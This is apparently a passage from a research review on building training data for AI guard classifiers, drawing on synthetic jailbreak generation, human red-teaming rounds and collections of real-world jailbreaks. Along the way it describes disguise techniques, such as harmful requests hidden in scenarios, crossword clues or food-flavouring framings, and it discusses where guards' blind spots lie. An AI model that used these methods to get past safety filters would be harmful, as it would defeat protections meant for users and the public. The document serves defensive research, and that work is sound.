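Another approach is to penalise repetition directly, as Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) do with IMAGINE, the method in *Forewarned is Forearmed*. They first fine-tune a Qwen model on 600 pairs of plain and disguised harmful instructions, so that it learns to hide a request inside a scenario. They then train six copies of this model in turn. The training objective pushes the embeddings of each copy's instructions away from those of the earlier copies, towards parts of the embedding space that the data doesn't yet cover. Two further terms keep the instructions on topic, and closer to harmful requests than to harmless ones.

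Liu and colleagues used the results to train protected models to refuse, rather than to train a guard. They also tested a version without the term that pushes the copies apart. The table gives the success rates of two attack methods against the trained models. TAP has a language model revise its attacks repeatedly, and ReNeLLM wraps a harmful request in a template.

| Protected model | Attack method | No added training | IMAGINE without the push | Full IMAGINE |
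|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | TAP | 48% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | ReNeLLM | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | TAP | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | ReNeLLM | 100% | 96% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 | TAP | 12% | 20% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | ReNeLLM | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The full method did better in every row, which is the most direct evidence here that pressure for variety makes training attacks more useful. The tests seem to have used only about 50 attacks each, so the smaller differences could be chance. ReNeLLM attacks still succeeded most of the time on all three models. An ordinary safety dataset alone reduced their success rate on Llama 3.1 to 30%, compared with 78% for IMAGINE, and the two together reduced it to 14%.

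A guard developer could generate training attacks in the same way, but the success rates might not carry over. The guard would also need to train on harmless requests in similar scenarios, or it might learn to block elaborate stories regardless of their content. Liu and colleagues checked that their models kept their general knowledge, but that doesn't show whether the models refused more harmless requests.

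The labels would also need checking, because only 8% to 20% of the generated instructions got harmful answers from the original models. The models may have detected the harm in the rest, but some disguises may have removed it, which would make the "harmful" label wrong.

IMAGINE may also steer the generator away from the attacks that matter most for inherited blind spots. The term that keeps instructions close to harmful requests uses embeddings from a Qwen model closely related to the generator. It will penalise an attack disguised so well that this model represents it much like an innocent request. The method can then produce many new disguises while avoiding those that models in this family represent as innocent.

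## Mixing several generator models

Adding generators from other model families is one way to get the disguises that a single family misclassifies as harmless. If the first generator never writes a certain type of attack but a second writes it once in 1,000 attempts, 50,000 attacks from the second will contain about 50 examples.

Models also differ in what they refuse to write. If one generator refuses nine in ten requests for a type of attack and another refuses one in ten, splitting requests evenly between them yields attacks for half of the requests, compared with a tenth from the first alone. *ToxiGAN* (2026), a method for generating toxic training text, suggests that safety training may hold language models back from writing truly toxic examples, even with customised prompts. Mixing won't help much if every generator has learned to refuse the same requests.

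Several models can also check each other's labels. Suppose seven models vote on attacks of a hard type, and each model misjudges 30% of them. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 13%. If three of the seven come from one family and always make the same mistakes, that rises to about 23%. The method of combining verdicts also matters. On exam-style questions, *FUSE* (2026), a method for combining models that check answers, beat the best single checker in all but one setting and a naive combination in every setting.

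### Shared gaps

Suppose each of three generators misses any given attack type with probability 0.2. If they miss types independently, the probability that all three miss a given type is 0.2³, or 0.8%. With ten generators, it would be about one in ten million.

Now suppose that all generators miss the same 10% of types for a shared reason, for example because those techniques don't appear in the public text that they all learned from. To keep each generator's overall miss rate at 20%, let each one also miss 11.1% of the remaining types, independently of the others. The share that all n generators miss is then

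0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111ⁿ

This falls from 20% with one generator to 11.1% with two and 10.1% with three, and is still 10% with 74. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second generator. Similarly, a third fixed classifier added little in Tramèr and colleagues' image experiments.

Nobody seems to have measured how much different generators' blind spots overlap for attacks, but different models tend to make the same mistakes on exam questions, which suggests that the overlap isn't negligible. Generated toxic text is another example. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used modified Llama 3 and Qwen models to write toxic versions of neutral texts, as training data for models that remove toxicity. Models trained on this data did up to 30% worse than models trained on human data. The researchers blame the small, repetitive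 vocabulary of insults in the generated texts. Combining the two families would presumably not have supplied the insults that neither used. Gaps in attack types may overlap more or less than these gaps in wording.

### Dilution

When the size of the training set is fixed, mixing generators can reduce the number of examples of an attack type that only one of them writes. In an even mix, the probability that an attack belongs to a given type is the average of the generators' probabilities for that type. Suppose one model writes a certain type once in 1,000 samples and no other model writes it at all. A set of 100,000 attacks from that model contains about 100 examples. In an even mix of 74 generators, the model supplies only about 1,350 of the 100,000 attacks, so the expected number of examples is 1.4, and there is about a 26% chance that the set contains none.

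A developer who doesn't know which model writes the rare type would get no more examples of it on average by picking one model at random. That choice has a 1 in 74 chance of yielding 100 examples, which also averages 1.4. The even mix makes it much more likely that the guard's training data includes the type at all, but usually only once or twice. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many examples the guard needs.

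The developer could instead collect 100,000 attacks from every generator. This would bring back the 100 examples, but they would be only one in 74,000 training examples, so the guard could do well in training while ignoring them.

A better approach is to choose generators by how much they differ and then sample their rare types more heavily. The developer could start with about 3,000 attacks from each candidate, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a type that the candidate writes once in 1,000 attempts. After sorting the attacks by type, the developer would keep the generators that wrote types the others didn't. The developer could then use those rare attacks as seeds for more of the same type, and cap the common types so that they don't fill the training set. Sorting is the hard part, because someone has to recognise that an odd-looking attack is a new type and not a bad example, and a model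 given this job may file it under an existing type.

### A guard with 74 generators

*SingGuard-NSFA* describes the most ambitious mix, used for a guard that Ant Group built for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. The guard screens for prompt injection and jailbreaks, malicious code, attempts to steal information, dangerous operations and requests that waste computing resources. Its developers divided these into 160 variants for users' queries and 25 for agents' responses, then asked 74 open models for examples of every variant.

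Each generator wrote its examples in pairs, one harmful and one similar-looking but harmless. For instance, a request for pi to a million decimal places, which could tie up a system, might be paired with a request for the first hundred digits. The guard then can't do well by flagging every mention of pi.

In a second round, the developers took at most one harmful example per generator and variant as a seed, and had the whole group of generators write new examples from each seed. They kept about 1,000 examples per variant, about 14 from each generator. This even mix prevents one model from dominating, but it also dilutes rare types. Favouring unusual seeds could have countered the dilution, but the developers describe no such preference. After translation into 132 other languages, the training set for queries had 935,405 examples.

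The 74 generators are less diverse than one might expect from so many models. Thirty are Qwen models, and many of the others are successive versions of one another, such as the nine from DeepSeek. If all 74 contributed equally, two randomly chosen examples would come from the same family about 22% of the time, roughly the same as in an even mix of four or five families. The prompts also cover only listed variants, so the generators are unlikely to write anything else.

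After generation, a Qwen model labelled every example, and the developers discarded those whose label did not match the generator's intended one. A larger Qwen model then checked the remaining examples in the same way. These filters remove mistakes, such as a supposedly harmful request that is harmless. They also remove attacks disguised well enough that either model labels them harmless, and harmless examples that look risky enough that either model labels them harmful.

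Filtering the attacks with a Qwen model may undo much of the benefit of using other families to write them. A DeepSeek or GLM model might write the kind of attack that Qwen models misclassify, but the filter would then discard it. The guard is also built on a Qwen model, so it may share the weakness.

Checkers from different model families would catch more wrong labels, but requiring them to agree could discard even more of the hard attacks. Suppose two checkers each recognise 30% of the attacks of a disguised type. Filtering keeps 30% if they recognise the same attacks, but only 9% if their errors are independent. A developer could avoid this loss by having people review the examples on which the checkers disagree.

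The filter also discarded translations whose label changed. The guard therefore gets fewer examples in languages where the labelling model has trouble recognising attacks, and these may be the languages where the guard needs them most.

**Test results.** The developers report F1, calculated from precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items flagged):

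F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All four sizes of the guard scored at least 94% on two test sets that the developers made with the same pipeline but different prompts. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, scored 96.95% on queries and 98.31% on responses. On a cross-source test of queries adapted from five public benchmarks, its F1 was 91.29% (85.76% precision, 97.58% recall), compared with 84.67% for the best competing guard.

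F1 depends on how much of a test set is harmful. About two-thirds of the cross-source items are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 80.5% there, compared with 63.5% on the developers' own queries. The table therefore lists false positives and false negatives separately, using rates calculated from the published scores and test set sizes.

| Guard | Attacks missed, developers' own queries | Attacks missed, cross-source | Harmless items flagged, developers' own queries | Harmless items flagged, cross-source |
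|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group's guard, 9B | 1.4% | 2.4% | 4% | 33% |
| AgentDoG1.5-FG | 9.9% | 0.5% | 20% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.5% | 13.0% | 2% | 51% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.5% | 40% |

Ant Group's guard missed few attacks, even when other people had written them. But it also flagged a third of the harmless items, which caused most of its drop in F1. As with Anthropic's prototype, this much over-blocking makes the low miss rate weaker evidence of good coverage.

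The other guards also flagged far more of the items labelled harmless in the cross-source test, and the labels may be part of the reason. The developers kept only texts with an identifiable risk from the five benchmarks, and they describe no other source of harmless items. The 1,120 items labelled harmless therefore seem to have originally been attacks. Seven models, three of them from the Qwen family, set the final labels by majority vote. Some of these texts may be harmless outside their original context, while others may be attacks that most of these models missed and the guards correctly flagged.

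If so, the guard's true precision is higher than reported. But the test would also hide any type of attack that most of the voters misjudge. At least six of the seven voters were also generators, and both Qwen models that filtered the training data also voted. The queries came from outside sources, but many of the models that labeled them also helped produce the training data.

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. No ablation in *SingGuard-NSFA* tests the effect of the number of generators alone. The closest compares training on the first round of examples, the second round, or both, but both rounds used all the generators. On the cross-source test, the 9-billion-parameter guard scored 90.23% with the first round, 91.37% with the second and 91.29% with both, so roughly doubling the data from the same generators made little difference.

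Another ablation used the data to train small classifiers on top of Llama Guard 3. Its F1 rose from 67.66% to 85.23% on the developers' own queries, so the data can also help a guard from another model family. On the cross-source test, F1 rose only from 82.28% to 85.26%, and precision fell slightly. The guard might have done about as well with five well-chosen generators, or even one. Testing this would require training it on equal amounts of data from one generator, from one model per family, and from all 74.

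### Comparisons of one generator with several

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ran a direct comparison on a different kind of guard. Their guard reads another model's step-by-step reasoning and looks for steps that don't follow from the earlier ones, which can be a sign that someone has tampered with the model or its instructions. They trained the same small Qwen model separately on three sets of 2,000 pieces of reasoning. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote one set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote another, and each wrote half of the third. They matched the sets for attack family, subject, label and length, then tested each guard on new reasoning from both generators and from Qwen-Plus, which had written none of the training data. The table gives a strict F1 score that requires the guard to identify the faulty steps and reach the right verdict.

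| Training data | Tested on GPT | Tested on DeepSeek | Tested on Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT only | 82.5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek only | 75.5 | 81.0 | 68.9 |
| Half from each | 79.0 | 79.1 | 76.4 |

Each single-generator guard did best on text from its own generator. The mixed guard did slightly worse on each familiar source than the guard trained only on that source, as one would expect when each source makes up less of the training data. But it beat the better single-generator guard by 4 points on the unfamiliar source. This gain is the best evidence here for mixing, because all three guards were trained on the same amount of data.

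This result, however, is evidence about attacks written by an unfamiliar model, not about unfamiliar types of attack. All three training sets contained the same attack families in the same proportions, so the guards may have learned features of GPT's or DeepSeek's style. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a guard from the same base model on one attack family and left out two others. It scored only 1.1 to 1.3 points lower on those two than a guard trained on all three. By contrast, when guards were tested on one generator's attacks, a guard trained on the other generator scored 6.5 to 7 points lower than one trained on the same generator. The experiments used different amounts of data. The attack families also all involve an unsupported step in the reasoning, so guards may generalise across them more easily than across jailbreaks.

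*GuardNet* (2026) offers less direct evidence, from an ordinary attack detector. Removing some of the detector's training datasets lowered its F1 by about 0.16, which the paper attributes to lost variety in the attacks. But the datasets differed in more than their generators, and the tests were small.

Mixing can also backfire. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained six language models to resist jailbreaks, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models became safest when both answers came from the model being trained and a separate model chose the better one. Drawing the answers from a pool of six or eleven models worked less well, and pairing a stronger model's answer with one of the trained model's own rejected answers worked worst. The source of the answers made almost no difference on tests of general ability.

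Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could easily tell GPT-4o's preferred answers from the trained model's rejected ones. They suspect that the models learned superficial differences in style instead of what made an answer safe. A guard could do the same if one generator wrote most of the harmful examples and another most of the harmless ones. It would learn to recognise the generator's style, and its scores would drop sharply on attacks from any other source. Having each generator write both the harmful and the harmless example in a pair, as Ant Group did, should largely prevent this, as long as filtering doesn't remove many more harmful examples than harmless ones from some generators.

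Research on other text classifiers is mostly inconclusive. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, generated training data for sorting tweets, Bible verses and voice commands in eight languages. Classifiers trained on data from three generators did consistently better than those trained on data from one, but they also had three times as much data. The best generator depended on the task. Classifiers sorting voice commands into 60 categories were 53% accurate when trained on GPT-4's data and 40% accurate when trained on data from a small Qwen model. For the sentiment of tweets, the Qwen data was slightly better, at 51% compared with 50%.

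Comparisons from language model training suggest that mixing generators affects wording more than meaning. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), models fine-tuned on text from several generators became better at predicting human writing and kept a more varied vocabulary, but the effect on variety of meaning was smaller. A guard trained on attacks from several generators might therefore fail less often on unfamiliar phrasing without covering many more types of attack.

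*BeyondWeb* (2025) comes closest to a null result. In its experiment, four models rephrased web text as training data for new language models. Three of the four produced data of nearly identical quality, and a generator's own test scores didn't predict how useful its data would be. The experiment didn't test a mix of generators. Rephrasing also mostly preserves a text's content, so the choice of generator probably matters less there than when models have to invent attacks.

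## Starting from attacks written by people

People can sometimes supply attack types that even a large set of generators misses, because they try things on a guard, notice what gets through and build on it. A developer can turn their discoveries into training data in a loop. People attack the current guard, and reviewers check that each successful attack is really harmful and label it. A generator then uses each one as a seed and writes many variants of it. The developer retrains the guard on the variants, and people attack the new version.

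Seeds help get an attack into a training set when generators rarely write it or models fail to recognise it. Suppose someone finds that a guard misses forbidden questions hidden in crossword clues. A generator might write such a crossword only once in a million attempts, but with an example in its prompt, it can write thousands. The variants can also inherit the seed's label, so no model has to recognise the attack. That benefit disappears if a model filters the variants and discards those it mistakes for ordinary puzzles. Seeds written by the generators themselves, like those in *SingGuard-NSFA*, can't add a type of attack that all the generators lack.

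### What expansion keeps and loses

Paraphrasing is the most cautious kind of expansion. Ilin and colleagues told a model to paraphrase training examples without introducing new ideas, and in another prompt told it to replace as many words as possible with synonyms. Paraphrasing keeps the attack's idea and usually its label. Paraphrasing and similar changes had only a limited effect on their guard's ToxicChat results.

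A freer rewrite adds variety, but it can lose whatever made the seed work. Perhaps the crossword got past the guard because its clues were short and misspelled. If the generator wrote full, correctly spelled clues instead, the guard would learn to catch crosswords like those but might still miss the original kind.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) includes a small check of what rewriting preserves. Uncensored language models rewrote 200 posts from the message board 4chan that an automated moderation tool had classified as harmful. The tool still classified 184 of the rewrites as harmful, and tests on those 184 pairs found no significant differences between original and rewrite. This is reassuring about plainly harmful text, but it is weak evidence about attacks that work because such tools miss them, since the researchers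 started with posts the tool already recognised.

Models also have their own writing habits. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gave GPT-3.5 some human-written examples and had it write new claims and questions about a text. GPT-3.5 copied more wording from the text than people did, and its questions were longer. If a generator copies wording in the same way when it writes attacks, it may repeat words that a human attacker took care to avoid.

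The choice of generator can greatly change the result, even with the same seeds. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from about 306,000 hateful 4chan posts and had GPT-4o describe the kind of person who might have written each one. They picked 1,285 of these descriptions and added 1,000 general ones. They then gave eight models the same 155,380 prompts, which asked for text in each person's voice about 34 groups. Half of the prompts asked for positive views. Llama 3.1 gave usable answers to 99% of the prompts and Claude 3 Haiku to 12%. A panel of automated judges labelled 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's usable answers as hate speech, the lowest share of any model, and 18.7% of Llama's, the highest.

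Expansion can also add vocabulary that the seeds lack. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), tweets generated from human-labelled examples contained many hateful terms missing from the originals. The paper still describes sarcasm and implicit hate as difficult for existing models, so the new vocabulary didn't solve the problem of disguised meaning.

A developer can check for losses by running the variants on the guard that the seed got past. If that guard blocks 950 of 1,000 variants, the expansion has probably removed what made the seed effective. The developer should also confirm that the other 50 still draw harmful answers from the protected model, since a variant may get through only because it has become harmless. It also helps to collect new human attacks in every round instead of expanding old variants again. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a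 common criticism of synthetic data is that repeated training on a model's own output can gradually narrow it.

### Comparisons of human and synthetic data

The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used much smaller models than most current guards. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a detector of offensive messages trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages the workers considered offensive but the detector would label safe. The workers saw each verdict and had two attempts to earn each point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful attacks, retrained the detector, and repeated this twice. From the second round on, an attack had to get past both the original detector and the latest one.

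For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no detector to beat. The table shows F1 on offensive messages for the original detector and for versions trained on 2,400 messages of each kind.

| Added training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Attacks on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
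| Attacks on the detector | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original detector's zero is by design, because the test contains only attacks it missed. People wrote both sets of messages, so human authorship alone can't explain the difference between the other two versions. Workers without a detector to beat tended to write typical examples, much as a generator does, and 18% of their messages contained profanity, compared with at most 2.6% in any round of attacks. A review of 100 messages of each kind found figurative language in 19 of the attacks and 11 of the others. This suggests that human-written attacks are most useful to guard developers when the writers can see what the guard misses.

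The training on attacks also lowered the detector's precision on Wikipedia comments from 85% to 71%, so a larger share of the comments it flagged were harmless.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach on a larger scale to detect hate speech. Twenty trained annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits meant to reverse the correct label, such as changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. This kept the detector from relying on a few telltale words. In the last two rounds, the annotators also took inspiration from hateful content they found online.

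The share of entries that fooled the detector fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the fourth, even though the annotators were becoming more skilled. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for specific weaknesses, rose from 60% to 95%. But in the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave the annotators a list of known weaknesses, some of which HateCheck also tests, so the HateCheck result probably overstates how well the detector would handle unfamiliar attacks.

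Neither experiment used text from a generator, but Bartolo and colleagues (2021) did in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*. Their "attacks" were hard questions about a passage of text, not harmful requests. They trained a generator on 10,000 ordinary questions and 30,000 that people had written to defeat earlier models, then used its output to train a question-answering model.

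A model trained only on synthetic questions did worse than one trained on human questions. On the hardest test, its F1 (how closely its answers match the correct ones) was 45.9 at best, compared with 54.2. The researchers then trained models on both kinds of questions and had new crowdworkers try to fool them. They assigned each worker to a model at random, and the last column shows the success rate averaged across workers.

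| Training data | F1 on the hardest test | Questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human questions | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| With human adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| With 315,000 synthetic questions as well | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| With another 1.5 million synthetic questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Adding synthetic questions to the human ones halved the workers' success rate, which is the best evidence here for expanding human attacks. The next 1.5 million synthetic questions improved neither the F1 nor the workers' success rate, and the model may even have become easier to fool. The fixed test was also a poor guide to how the models would do against people. Human adversarial questions doubled the F1 but lowered the workers' success rate only slightly, while the first batch of synthetic questions, which halved that rate, raised the F1 only slightly.

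Bartolo and colleagues also had the labelling problem. In a manual check of 30 questions per generator, 23% were faulty when the generator had learned only from adversarial questions, usually because the intended answer was wrong, and 7% were faulty when it had also learned from ordinary questions. Keeping only the questions that six models all answered as intended gave an F1 of 40.3 on the hardest test. Replacing the intended answer when several models agreed on a different one kept twice as many questions and gave an F1 of 44.6. But this method would fail for a disguised attack that most of the models judge harmless.

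No recent study of guards seems to have repeated this comparison of human, synthetic and combined attacks. The closest is *PersonaHate*, a hate speech study that further trained the detector from *Learning from the Worst* on synthetic text. The detector's average F1 on four outside test sets rose from 75.2 to 78.1. A different model trained only on the synthetic text reached about 77.5, so the detector's earlier training on four rounds of human attacks seems to have added little.

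The tests differed from those behind the older result, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Three of the four test sets contain posts from social media and the fourth contains text from language models, so none measures resistance to people trying to evade the detector. Vidgen and colleagues also did not count attacks on men or heterosexuals as hate speech, while one of the test sets does, so some of the improvement may come from learning the new definition.

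Recent comparisons of human and automated attackers, including *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) and *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), found that automated methods succeed more often on most tasks. They also found that people sometimes do better when a task needs a new idea, and that combining human and machine ideas works better than either alone. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that differences in skill and in the cost of each attempt make such comparisons difficult.

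### How many seeds an attack type needs

Small amounts of human data can have a large effect. Ashok and May trained models to check facts and answer questions, using 5,000 examples in most cases. Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results. In one dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding about 17,000 synthetic ones. In another, the median estimate was that 237 synthetic examples would match the 200 human ones, because the model had nearly stopped improving with more data of either kind.

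Human data helped even when the training and test questions came from different datasets, which suggests that it did more than match the style of the test questions, which people also wrote. The synthetic data was about as varied as the human data by the researchers' measure, which counted duplicates, so a lack of variety doesn't easily explain why it helped less. These were ordinary examples, however, and the results don't show how many seeds a new type of attack would need.

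The figures for attacks are less precise. In Dinan and colleagues' third round, 800 new training attacks raised F1 from 0 to 59.9 on other attacks from that round. The zero exaggerates the improvement because the workers had selected attacks that the second round's detector missed. The first round's detector, which they no longer had to beat, scored 32.1 on the same attacks despite having less training. Each round also mixed many kinds of attack, so we can't work out a number per type.

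The type of attack matters as well as the number of examples. Vidgen and colleagues' dataset had 3,439 entries of subtle or implicit hate and 606 threats. In the last round, 44.5% of the subtle entries still fooled the detector, compared with 18.3% of the threats. A type that depends on hidden meaning may need many more seeds than one with recognisable wording.

Seeds also have to cover the variation within a type. Suppose one in ten crossword attacks writes its clues backwards, and the generator never does this on its own. Five independent seeds have a 41% chance of including at least one such attack, while 30 seeds have a 96% chance. Expanding the five seeds into 5,000 variants would leave the chance at 41%. This is only an illustration, but Sangfor, a security company, also uses a minimum of 30 examples per new technique, while a method called rapid response is meant to work from only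 a few.

A small number of seeds can also have little effect in a large training set. When Vidgen and colleagues trained their third detector, the second round's entries would have made up less than 2% of the data without repetition. They repeated the first round's entries five times and the second round's a hundred times, which raised the score on the next round's test by about two points. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) cites earlier work in which repeating examples sometimes worked about as well as adding generated ones.

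Developers may need to collect seeds in each format. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained language models to resist successful attacks, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over from text to code. Those models learned to refuse rather than classify, so a guard might generalise better.

### Cost, recruits and incentives

Human attacks become more expensive as the guard improves. Bartolo and colleagues paid $0.20 per question, plus a $0.50 bonus if an expert confirmed that it had fooled the model. Excluding the expert's time, a successful question costs about $1.64 at a success rate of 17.6% and about $2.77 at 8.8%. Jailbreaks of a modern guard cost far more. Anthropic's first bug bounty paid out about $95,000. Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour over four months and also needed experts in online hate to train them and settle disputed labels.

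A small group of writers can pass its blind spots on to a detector trained on their work. Vidgen and colleagues' detector did well when the same annotators had written both the training and the test entries, but its performance dropped substantially on entries from annotators whose work wasn't in the training data. People have narrow habits even on simple tasks. Ashok and May found that human question writers strongly favoured answers near the start of a passage, while the model used more of the text. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that human testers may overlook some kinds of attack.

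The three older experiments were all in English, and attacks often depend on local knowledge. One of Dinan and colleagues' examples relies on many cultures finding it offensive to eat cats, so a translation of it wouldn't be offensive everywhere. To address this, *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) starts from a handful of English examples and changes both the language and the targets of the hate to produce training data in Hindi and Vietnamese. A developer still needs someone who knows which targets and expressions are realistic where the language is spoken.

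Incentives can also narrow the attacks. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators found a sentence that worked and resubmitted it with only the name of the group changed, partly to raise their success rate. The researchers banned such templates. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants in Anthropic's bounty, which paid for half-detailed answers, might have found stronger attacks with better incentives. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question, but only four contained answers to the hardest. A developer who expanded every success equally would get far more training data about the easiest question.

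The rules of the task also limit what people find. By the third round, Dinan and colleagues' workers scored an average of 1.6 points out of 5, down from 4.56 in the first. The researchers then let them write replies within a conversation, where "Yes, you should definitely do it!" could answer someone who had asked about hurting themselves. The workers' average rose to 2.89 against the best detector so far.

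Attacks written by people may not be fully independent of language models. Some participants in Anthropic's bounty used other models to help develop their attacks. Their reports could still contain attacks that the guard's generator would never have produced, but a developer who wants seed attacks unlike those that models usually write should find out how people developed them.

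## Training on jailbreaks observed in use

People who attack a deployed system for their own reasons don't have to follow the rules of a bounty or a task description. Some of them use jailbreaks that no generator or paid red-teamer has produced, and a developer can collect these and train the guard on them. How often a generator would write a type of attack then no longer matters. What matters is how often attackers use the type and whether anyone notices. If N real attacks reach the system, a share p_k of them belongs to type k, and the guard misses a fraction m_k of that type, a developer who relies on the guard to find attacks collects on average

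N × p_k × (1 − m_k)

examples of it. Suppose attackers use two types equally often, and the guard catches 98% of one and 2% of the other. The collected data will contain 49 examples of the first type for each example of the second. A developer therefore needs ways to find attacks that don't depend on the guard.

### Production samples and public collections

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier partly on its own users' traffic. The classifier detected harmful content such as hate speech rather than jailbreaks, but examples of that content were also rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

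The researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine which examples people label next. They drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the classifier. People then labelled some texts picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classification was least certain. In one experiment, this method picked about 2,000 texts from 500,000 in each round. About 40% of those texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

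Another experiment added different kinds of data in turn. The table gives AUPR on production traffic.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hateful content | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples as well | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| With 60,000 production examples as well | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.443 |

Production data helped far more than synthetic data in all three categories. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of the synthetic data came from templates meant to stop the classifier from treating mentions of certain groups as hateful. For the rarest categories, active learning still found too few examples, so the researchers had a model write more based on the real ones. These helped once people had labelled them. Adding a much larger set of synthetic examples that people had not checked made the classifier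 worse.

Two of the three ways of choosing texts depend on the classifier's own scores. If the classifier confidently labels a type of attack as harmless, only the random sample can include that type. If one query in 100,000 uses it, a round of 2,000 texts would have about a 2% chance of including even one example, even if all the texts were chosen at random.

Public collections followed, including *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which gathered real queries to an open-source chatbot and found that models trained on existing toxicity datasets did poorly on them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searched 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and found 1,405 jailbreak prompts among 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. Most accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100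 days.

Shen and colleagues also showed why training on the exact prompts isn't enough. After an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the collected prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The most effective ones still had a success rate of 48%, and changing a tenth of their words raised it to 86%. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes mining jailbreak tactics from real conversations, by hand and with GPT-4, and recombining them into a training set called WildJailbreak. The new combinations can differ from every prompt in those conversations, but the tactics still have to appear there.

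A fixed collection also becomes outdated. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also had to clean the data, keeping about 900 of the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection. Many of the others were long role-plays that were written to get explicit stories and couldn't be reused for other requests. Newer systems therefore keep collecting and checking attacks after deployment.

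### Sangfor's self-evolving guard

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), at the security company Sangfor. Since April 2026, Sangfor has used SESG to update its commercial guard, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

SESG looks for unfamiliar topics by comparing live traffic with the guard's training data. It turns each conversation into an embedding, finds the ten most similar training examples, and calculates

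novelty score = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over those ten examples

A conversation scores 0.1 if its ten nearest examples have an average similarity of 0.9, and 0.5 if the average is 0.5. To set the threshold, SESG scores every training example against the rest of the training data and uses the 99th percentile of those scores. It groups the conversations above the threshold into clusters and sends clusters of at least 30 conversations to Sangfor's security team. The team decides whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

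The novelty score doesn't use the guard's verdict, so it can flag harmful conversations that the guard passed with full confidence. It can still miss a well-disguised attack. In the attacks described by Cunningham and colleagues, chemical reagents were presented as food flavourings, and such a conversation might resemble ordinary cooking questions in the training data.

Ming and colleagues use the novelty score only to find new harmful topics. They consider automatic detection of new jailbreak *techniques* unreliable, so the security team collects those by hand from customer feedback, internal red teaming, recent papers and security forums. Some of the "observed" techniques may therefore never have appeared in customers' traffic. Even for harmful topics, Ming and colleagues write that they learn about gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.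 They don't report how many threats the score found.

Once the team has confirmed a threat and supplied a description with at least 30 examples, the rest of the round runs automatically:

1. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new technique, a model first turns the examples into rewriting rules. For attacks in classical Chinese, one rule replaces explicit terms with allusions. SESG then applies the rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that already have labels.
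2. A model checks the new examples against the team's description of what counts as harmful. For gambling, it has to distinguish advice on betting from advice against it.
3. The current guard classifies each example eight times. SESG keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or classifies with low confidence, and only some of the easy ones.
4. SESG trains a new guard from the original base model on all the data kept so far. It releases the guard if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and F1 on any earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points. A guard that falls short goes through either a reinforcement learning stage or another round of data generation.

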